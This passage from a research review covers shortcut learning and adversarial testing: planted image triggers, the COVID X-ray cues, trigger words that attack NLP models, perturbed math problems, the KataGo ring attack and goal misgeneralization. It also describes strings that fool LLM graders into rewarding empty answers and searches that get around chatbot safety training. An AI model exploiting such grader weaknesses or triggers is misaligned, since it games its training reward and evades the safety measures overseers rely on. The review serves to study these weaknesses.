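The natural-object triggers most resemble real shortcuts, because the researchers changed only the labels of existing photographs, about one in 1,500 for each trigger. These triggers worked on 31% to 43% of test images, compared with more than 80% for the other types of trigger.

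Casper and colleagues then applied nine tools that construct images to reveal what a network responds to. For each trigger, a tool supplied ten images, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best tools were feature-level adversaries, a variant that retrains the generator, and SNAFUE, which looks for natural images that affect the network's inner activations in a similar way to the generated patches. With the best single tool, people chose correctly only 49% of the time, and no tool helped them find the style triggers.

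Showing the images from all nine tools together gave the highest score, but the margin was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 methods that highlight the most influential pixels in an image. Even on images that contained a patch trigger, most of these methods had trouble beating a simple edge detector.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a new record on the same benchmark, set by a modified version of the generator method. The competition also asked entrants to identify four secret natural-object triggers without a list of options. Two of the five entries identified all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two others found three, and SNAFUE found one. Style triggers were still hard to identify.

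One of the two successful entries used *TextCAVs* (2024), a method that needs no pictures of the suspected cue. It uses CLIP, a model that represents text and images in a common space, to convert a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's inner activations. It measures how much a small step in that direction would raise the score for the target class. To find the secret triggers, the entry ranked words by how much more the altered network responded to them than an ordinary ImageNet network did.

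Comparing against an unaltered network, as the other successful entry also did, makes the task easier than finding a real shortcut. An ordinary network trained on the same photographs would probably have learned the same natural shortcuts, so the comparison would hide them. Planted triggers may also be easier to find because training tends to link them strongly to their answers. The 49% from the original benchmark also depends on a list of options that included the correct one. An auditor of a real model has no such list and doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

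### Planted shortcuts as a check on the method

Researchers can also create networks that depend on a planted cue for almost every answer, rather than only for the few images that contain a planted trigger. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 training image, typically changing each color value by about 6/255. The patterns varied within each class, but even a linear classifier could easily tell which class a pattern belonged to. A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached only 13.5% accuracy on unmodified test images, compared with 94.7% after normal training. It had learned little from the visible objects, even though they were still recognizable.

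Low accuracy on unmodified images doesn't prove that the network uses the planted cue, since it may have failed to learn anything. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) describe a more direct check in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*. They add the cue to test images. If the network follows only the cue, accuracy should be 100% when the cue belongs to the correct class, 0% when it belongs to a wrong class, and 10%, the same as guessing, when it is chosen at random. They applied this check to four kinds of planted cue.

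| Planted cue | Cue of the correct class | Cue of a wrong class | Random cue | Average ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur specific to the class | 93.2% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.54 |
| One altered pixel | 86.3% | 0.9% | 12.4% | 0.68 |
| Generated noise pattern | 100% | 0% | 10.4% | 0.09 |
| Faint grid pattern | 99.99% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 0.03 |

The two patterns in the lower rows determine nearly every answer. The results for blur are less clear, perhaps because some blurs look alike or the network still uses some of the image content.

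Swapping a cue can reveal more than an ordinary attack because some cues are too large for an ordinary attack to change much, as the sizes in the last column (on a scale from 0 to 1) show. An attacker with the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, could roughly cancel the faint grid but could barely change the altered pixel, as with the pixel code in the MNIST digits. The attack might still succeed by exploiting some other weakness, but it would then suggest the wrong cause.

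Networks like these could also help measure $a$, the rate of successful attacks among models with a shortcut, because the rule they use is known. But the estimate would apply mainly to shortcuts that dominate a network. Real shortcuts usually have exceptions in the training data, and a network can combine such shortcuts with the intended features. When Yu and colleagues perturbed only 80% of the training images, test accuracy rose to 86.3%, almost the same as after training on the unmodified 20% alone.

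### The cues behind the COVID-19 detectors

The chest X-ray study by DeGrave and colleagues (2021) shows how these steps work together in a real application. In its main dataset, the 408 positive images came from publications and websites, while all 112,120 negative images came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations before attributing the drop in performance at other hospitals to shortcuts. Simpler networks did no better on data from other hospitals. The gap also remained when they counted an image from those hospitals as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Training on positive and negative images from the same region of Spain did not solve the problem.

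To find candidate cues, they generated counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray might look if it had the opposite label. They used a CycleGAN, which trains two generators together, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. Two more networks are trained to distinguish the generated images from real ones, which pushes the generators to imitate every visible difference between the groups. The generators are also trained to return an X-ray almost unchanged after it passes through both, which keeps each converted image close to its original.

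Some of the changes were medically sensible, such as making the lungs more or less opaque. But the generators also added or removed side markers and annotations, and altered the brightness at the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the converted images the opposite label, so the changes included most of the features the classifiers used. This result doesn't show which changes mattered, because the CycleGAN learned the differences between the image collections, not the classifiers' rule.

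DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested individual cues by hand, starting with the marker swap described earlier. In the pair of X-rays they present, the swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million (a log-odds increase of 13.85) and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. Of 1,000 random patch swaps, only four had a larger effect on the negative image and none had a larger effect on the positive one. The markers lie outside the lungs, so swapping them leaves the signs of disease intact.

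The researchers also suspected that the networks used the position of the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to its top corners multiplied the odds of a positive prediction by about 700. Because this edit also covers whatever was in the corners, they compared it with moving random patches to the same place. The random patches had a significantly smaller effect. These numbers come from individual examples and don't measure the average effect of either cue.

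DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared at other hospitals, and patient positioning could explain part of the rest. A news article from their computer science department, the Allen School (2021), makes the stronger claim that the models ignored clinically significant indicators. But the study's maps of influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, so its evidence better supports heavy reliance on shortcuts than complete neglect of the disease.

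### Newer tools for medical images

More recent work automates parts of this search. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses a separate "detective" network for each suspected cue, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can distinguish positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method checks only the cues for which someone has trained a detective. Developers can also search for some obvious cues before training a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes free software that checks large X-ray collections and suggests images for manual review.

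Some cues are invisible to people, so looking at counterfactual images or highlighted pixels would not reveal them. Networks can often tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, while doctors generally can't say which features indicate it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) looks for such shortcuts by comparing three networks: the diagnostic network under test, one trained to make the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. The method ranks image regions by their influence on each network's answer and combines the rankings over many images. If the tested network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced network's, it may be using sex as a shortcut, and the regions that account for the resemblance show where to look.

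To make the comparison, researchers must name the suspected attribute and have labels for it. The comparison is also only correlational, since two networks can use the same region for different reasons. Achara and colleagues then weakened the suspected regions at test time, which reduced the differences in accuracy between groups.

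## Altered questions and trigger words as tests of language models

Text has no direct equivalent of a faint pixel change. Replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a tester can't assume that a small edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Some researchers instead make edits whose effect on the correct answer they know, such as changing the names or numbers in a math problem or adding an irrelevant sentence. Others search for a string of words or symbols that changes the model's answer, whether or not the string makes sense.

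Failures on edited questions and failures on strings found by search support different conclusions. A person could have written the edited question, so the model would probably make the same error in ordinary use, and the edit suggests which rule caused the error. A string found by search, like a pixel perturbation, can exploit either a learned pattern or a quirk of one network, and few users would type it. However, a search can expose a weakness nobody suspected.

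### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested systems that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by copying a phrase from the paragraph. Such a system might simply look for a phrase of the right type near words from the question. To test for this, Jia and Liang added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", whose answer is Prague, a program changed the name and the year, made up an answer of the right type, and produced the statement "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and discarded any sentence that conflicted with the correct answer.

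With the most damaging of up to five such sentences, the average F1 score of sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures the word overlap between the given and the correct answer, from 0 to 100. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because anyone is likely to slip at least once in several attempts. With one randomly chosen sentence, people lost only 3.4 points, while the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely lost about 32, so the altered questions were not much harder in themselves.

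They also searched for ten-word strings that didn't have to be grammatical. The average score of the four systems fell to 6.7 when the search could use words from the question, and to 46.1 when it could use only common words. The difference fits the suspected rule of matching words with the question, but the loss of nearly 30 points from common words alone probably has other causes too.

Jia and Liang describe these systems as too stable because they treat a sentence about Tadakatsu as if it were about Tesla, which is an example of excessive invariance in text.

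### Testing for a rule named in advance

Researchers can also start from a rule they suspect a model uses and write questions on which that rule fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They suspected that models use three rules, each of which gives the answer "yes" when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in a certain way. MNLI, a standard training set, contains many more examples that support these rules than examples that contradict them.

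| The rule answers "yes" if the hypothesis is | Example where this is wrong | Training examples for / against |
|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

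The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Half of them fit the rules and half contradict them. Four models trained on MNLI were almost always right when the rules gave the correct answer. When the rules were wrong, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. If the artificial sentences had only made the models' answers unreliable, accuracy would probably have been near 50%, so a score near zero is good evidence of a systematic rule.

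BERT, the most advanced of the four, recognized 39% of the pairs in which "the actor and the doctor" had done something together but not to each other, but none of the pairs in which the subject and object had changed places. Other research had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced the problem. The researchers wrote the templates without searching for each model's errors, so the test meets the earlier requirement that researchers choose the changed conditions independently of the model.

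### From a trigger word to a named shortcut

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, went in the other direction, from a successful attack to the rule behind it. They searched for a trigger $t$, a short string that pushes a model toward a chosen wrong answer $\tilde y$ when added to any input $x$:

$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde y,\, f(t;x))\big]$$

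The search starts with a neutral word such as "the" and replaces it with other whole words, because words are discrete and can't be changed gradually like the pixels in an image attack. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would lower the loss, tries the most promising candidates on a batch of inputs, and repeats this with the next batch.

On SNLI, another inference dataset, the search found the trigger word "nobody". Adding it before the hypothesis cut the accuracy of the two models used in the search from about 89% to below 0.2% on pairs whose correct answer is "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis). A third model, not used in the search, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. With the trigger added, one of the models labeled 99.4% of these pairs "contradiction".

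To explain this, Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each hypothesis word $w$ was associated with each label $\ell$ in the dataset:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,\ell)=\log\frac{P(w,\ell)}{P(w)\,P(\ell)}$$

This measure, pointwise mutual information, is zero if the word and the label are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than expected by chance. "Nobody" ranked highest. Earlier studies had found such associations in SNLI and called them annotation artifacts, because they come from the way people wrote the examples. The suspected shortcut was therefore to treat certain words in the hypothesis as signs of contradiction, regardless of the premise.

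They confirmed this with an attack that required no search. They took the words most associated with "contradiction" in the dataset and placed them before the hypotheses of entailment pairs. One model's accuracy fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". They chose the words from counts in the data rather than from the model's gradient, so the drops are unlikely to be an accident of one network. The check resembles the copy/paste attacks on image classifiers.

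"No" and "nobody" are imperfect evidence because a reader could take them as negating the hypothesis, which would make "contradiction" a defensible answer, but "tv" doesn't have this problem. For contradiction pairs, even the best triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect the drop is small because the models recognize entailment by word overlap, as HANS also suggests, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap for every pair.

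Other triggers are harder to trace to a shortcut. In reading comprehension, triggers containing a preset answer made one system give that answer to nearly half of all "who", "when" and "where" questions. Adding words associated with each question type, without searching for an effective trigger, hardly helped the attack, so simple word associations were not the main cause. But when the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the triggers worked every time for these three types, which suggests that the system selects a phrase of the right type. For movie reviews, the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, but its wording suggests no rule that the model might follow. Similar searches can find strings that get around a chatbot's safety training, but these attacks rarely identify a shortcut.

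### One math problem and its altered versions

Later tests check whether language models solve math problems by following the problem's logic or a familiar pattern. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 test questions from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made sets with extra steps and a set called NoOp, which adds a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The table illustrates these changes with one of their NoOp problems. The second and third versions are invented.

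| Version | Problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
| New name and numbers | Mia picks 31, then 40, then twice 31 | 31 + 40 + 62 = 133 |
| Extra step | Oliver then gives away 12 | 178 |
| Irrelevant clause | Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average | 190 |

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The next table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 25 models tested.

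| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. They suggested that training problems mostly contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, a rule such as "use every number" would have worked in training and would count as a shortcut. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question did not generally remove the drop. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) shows similar behavior in a later model, OpenAI's o3, which tried to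 use the numbers in inserted sentences.

### Does a change of numbers really lower accuracy?

The drops for new names and numbers are small enough that chance could explain many of them. If a model's true accuracy is 85%, its score on 100 randomly chosen questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, nearly as large as Phi-3-mini's 4.3-point drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original questions as exact in their significance tests. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) used the study as an example of weak statistics and argued for treating both scores as samples. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops are not significant under that assumption. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was above the center of the scores on altered sets, but these 21 results are not independent evidence because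 all the models answered the same 100 questions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical model that lets difficulty vary by template. Only eight models' performance changed significantly, even before correcting for the number of models tested. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals. To adjust for this, they measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding the base-10 logarithms of those written as digits. The kiwi problem scores $\log 44+\log 58\approx 3.4$, and with 144 and 158 instead it would score about 4.4. After this adjustment, the drop remained significant for only four of the eight models.

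Changing the instructions also helped to separate the causes. For Phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, which points to weak arithmetic. For Gemma 2B, the drop disappeared when the model first listed the given quantities, so it may have had trouble keeping track of them. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent. The study used only 100 templates, so it could have missed small drops.

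Memorization is another possible cause, because GSM8K questions have been public since 2021. A memorized answer is still correct when only the names change, but not when the numbers do. Mirzadeh and colleagues found this pattern, but larger numbers would produce it too. An abstract listed on the research site Wizwand reports that automatic number changes lowered GSM8K accuracy by 12 to 26 points for three newer open models, including DeepSeek-R1 (70B) and GPT-OSS (120B). On two other sets of arithmetic problems, most scores stayed near or above 98%, so new numbers alone don't make these models fail. The GSM8K drop could come from memorized questions, longer problems or mistakes in the automatic edits.

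### Is the irrelevant clause really irrelevant?

The NoOp drops are too large to be sampling noise, but the added clauses may be ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 945 new problems of this kind, since the original set is not public. The drop was almost the same as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added clause was truly irrelevant and approved only 117 of the problems. On these, accuracy was at most two points lower than without the clause, and no difference was statistically significant.

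In one rejected clause, reviewers had changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could well affect the total. An approved clause described a discount for buying at least 50 items when the question involved fewer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that the models reasonably assume a questioner mentions a fact because it matters.

However, the filtering may have made the test too easy. A language model could call a clause ambiguous because it misleads language models, and removing such clauses would hide a shortcut that the models share. One rejected clause gave only an item's price from the month before, €12, which most people would probably ignore when calculating today's price. Another auditing model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. Human judgments like those Jia and Liang collected would be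 a better filter, because they would show whether people also subtract the small kiwis.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the error inside Llama 3.3 70B. As a control, they wrote neutral clauses with the same length and numbers as the distracting ones. For problems that the model solved with the neutral clause but not with the distracting one, they copied its internal activations for the neutral version into its processing of the distracting version. Copying fully restored the probability of the correct answer up to layer 22 of 80, but had almost no effect by layer 36. In other experiments, the layers between 22 and 36 determined which operations the model would perform, such as whether to subtract.

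Qu and Gomes also doubled the output of 134 components in these layers that tended to steer the model away from the distracting clause. The model then solved 51% of the problems it had failed, compared with 19% when they doubled a similar number of randomly chosen components in other layers. They conclude that the model's problem-solving procedure fails at one stage rather than as a whole. This is evidence against the broad claim that the model can't reason, but it doesn't settle whether the error is a shortcut. The model would choose the wrong operation whether it subtracted the five kiwis out of habit or interpreted the question as asking to exclude them.

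### Current models and harder alterations

Simple rewording now has little effect on most models. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1% on the original problems and 96.4% on reworded ones. Claude Opus fell from 75.4% to 72.1%, and the open model Qwen3-32B from 89.2% to 84.8%.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) made much stranger changes to problems from AIME, an American high-school math competition, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the letters in a zigzag, and told the model how to undo them. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while the open models Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B lost 47% and 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer.

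Golikov and colleagues infer that the open models depend too much on standard formatting, but the models also had the extra task of decoding the text. Rearranged letters are hard for language models to read because they process text in chunks of several letters. On one set of problems, Gemini solved 99% when the text ran back and forth across the page but 65% when it ran up and down. The mathematics was identical, so the difference reflects the difficulty of decoding.

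Alterations can also be too mild to expose a shortcut. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple changes, which leave the solution method intact, from hard ones, which require a different method. Suppose a model finds the smallest value of $x+9/x$ for positive $x$ by setting the two terms equal. This gives the correct answer, 6, and it works for any positive number in place of 9, so changing that number would never reveal the trick. For $x+9/x^2$, however, the trick gives about 4.16, when the correct answer is about 3.93. A drop in accuracy on the hard version is still ambiguous, because the new problem might also be harder for a model that doesn't use the trick.

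### Meaningless strings that fool graders

Developers also use language models to judge whether an answer matches a reference solution, and the verdict can serve as a reward in training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that such judges, including GPT-4o, sometimes accept a bare symbol or a stock phrase in place of an answer.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) automated the search for such strings. Its method builds strings of one to seven tokens (words or parts of words) from the continuations to which the grader assigns high probability at the point where the submitted answer should appear. In 22 of 24 tested combinations of six open graders and several datasets, the graders accepted the resulting strings as correct more than 90% of the time, compared with 54% to 72% for an earlier hand-picked set. The strings are more natural than the gibberish that gradient-based searches tend to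 produce, which a model in training would never write. A model could therefore produce these strings by chance and earn rewards without solving anything.

The graders were harder to fool when the strings accompanied an incorrect solution. Omni-Judge accepted 58.1% of these answers and Llama 3.2 3B accepted 27.5%, but the Qwen and Gemma graders accepted at most 23%. Most graders therefore respond to an answer's content when it has any, but the near-empty answers show that a grader can also approve a response that contains no solution.

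It is less clear that the graders are rewarding the form of the string. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes the problem to graders that solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the answer, and reports that larger models do this more. Such a grader may approve any submission because its own solution matches the reference. Pairing the string with a wrong reference solution would help separate the two explanations. A grader that relies on its own solution should then reject the string, while one that responds to the string's form should still accept it.

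## Adversarial search for misgeneralized policies and goals

An agent such as a game-playing program acts over many steps, so an attacker can steer it into unusual situations instead of making small changes to its input. The attacker might be an opponent who plays legal moves in a board game, or someone who chooses the maze an agent is placed in. Neither attack needs a perturbation budget, because the rules of the environment determine what is allowed, and a lost game is an error however strange the position. It is harder to tell which goal, or which rule for judging positions, caused the failure.

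### The ring attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. The number of visits in a search is roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that with 128 visits, KataGo is already better than any human.

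The adversary was a second program trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It started with random weights, played against successively stronger versions of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to KataGo's weights or gradients, so uninformative gradients could not have protected KataGo.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. When Wang and colleagues prohibited such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it exploited a different weakness.

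In a typical game, the adversary plays poorly from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. The adversary places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that eventually forms a ring. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from the outside. For most of this time, KataGo could easily save its stones with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might find. Instead, it plays elsewhere until the ring can no longer escape, and the capture decides the game. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture.

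The table shows how often the adversary beat the KataGo network without the passing patch. The adversary always used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. In ten decisive positions from an earlier version of the attack, KataGo chose a losing move every time with 1,600 visits, but it chose a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. In five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

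The adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins point to a specific weakness in KataGo rather than to greater overall skill. After studying the adversary's games, a Go expert on the team exploited the same weakness without help from a computer, winning 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage, and beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo.

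### What KataGo had learned about groups

The attack suggests that KataGo estimates the safety of a group by a rule that usually works but fails for large rings. David Wu, KataGo's creator, describes a likely rule in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly passes information between neighboring points on the board. A simple way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the total can return to where it started and keep growing. If a ring has five liberties and the count goes around twice, the network counts ten, so the ring looks much safer than it is.

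To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it has already included. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in less than 0.1% of normal games, so the network would have gained little in self-play from learning the more complicated rule. If Wu is right, the simpler rule is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because it works in self-play but fails when an opponent makes rings common.

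Wu also tested the explanation by editing positions. Breaking the ring corrected KataGo's evaluation, even when the inner group remained surrounded. These edits showed that the ring caused the error, much as the copy/paste attacks identified visual cues, but they did not show that the network counts liberties repeatedly. Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation is broadly correct, though perhaps wrong in its details.

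Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that only one contained a ring, while the best move and the safety of every group stayed the same. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (separate maps of the board) differed between the two positions across the entire board. The same channels differed between the original network and a later one trained on ring positions. When they made a similar edit to a ring that was already broken, these channels did not change.

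These channels therefore respond to rings, but Wang and colleagues did not determine what they compute. Training on ring positions had already changed earlier layers, especially from about layer 21, so the error may start before layer 26. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's internals, mentions the ring attack as an interesting application for this kind of analysis. Repeated counting of liberties is still a plausible hypothesis, but nobody has confirmed it from the activations.

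### Defenses and the attacks that beat them

After the attack became known, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

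Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defenses. The first was iterated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the second, they trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. They estimate that this program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

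| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, found by a separate search | 512 | 81% |
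| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the first attack in the table won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But every defended program lost to some new adversary, and each of these attacks took only a fraction of the computing power used to train KataGo.

People see little difference between the rings and can defend against all of them about equally well. If KataGo had learned a general rule for rings, a somewhat larger ring should not have fooled it. The new attacks therefore suggest that the defenses mostly taught it to handle particular kinds of ring. In *Beyond the board*, Wu explains that there are so many kinds because properties such as a ring's size, how many liberties each group has, and whether the inner group can survive combine in a huge number of ways. Any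 one adversary probably finds one or two weaknesses and exploits them without searching for others.

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo receives this rule as an input, yet Wu found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. The same arrangement of stones is usually harmless in normal games, where the rule almost never matters, so ignoring the rule looks like another shortcut. A search limited to rings would have missed it.

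The vision transformer results weaken one part of Wu's explanation, because this network doesn't have to pass information from neighbor to neighbor but still makes the same kind of mistake. It even lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design is not the cause, and suspect self-play training or deep learning in general. The rarity of rings in self-play could still explain why both networks failed to learn the correct rule.

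Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network with both on 24 ring positions from the attack. Tseng and colleagues describe concurrent work on such a hybrid, which was more robust on such positions than a similarly sized convolutional network but still vulnerable.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

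KataGo plays to win but misjudges some positions. An agent can also competently pursue a goal that its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this, using agents trained through rewards for their actions (reinforcement learning). The paper defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing something other than the intended reward.

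CoinRun is a video game in which the agent has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. Collecting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in training, so training didn't favor the intended goal.

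Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure to separate goal misgeneralization from a loss of ability. They counted it as a failure of ability if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin and reached the end. They point out that this distinction is harder to draw for classifiers, where it is unclear whether an adversarial example reflects a lack of ability or a different rule.

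How often the agent collects the coin can be misleading, because the coin often lies in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done better merely because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found evidence that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Methods that relied on its internal state asked only after it had already made mistakes, perhaps because a coin in an unusual place did not register as unfamiliar.

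Even when the behavior is clear, several goals may explain it. The CoinRun agent could be moving right or heading for the wall at the end, and further experiments by Langosco and colleagues support "move right". They also found that the part of the agent that chooses actions and the part that predicts rewards had learned different substitute goals. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. As with the stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues, whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers intended, which here could be either the shape or the color.

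In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was placed. But both remedies require developers to know in advance that the coin's position matters.

### Choosing levels by regret

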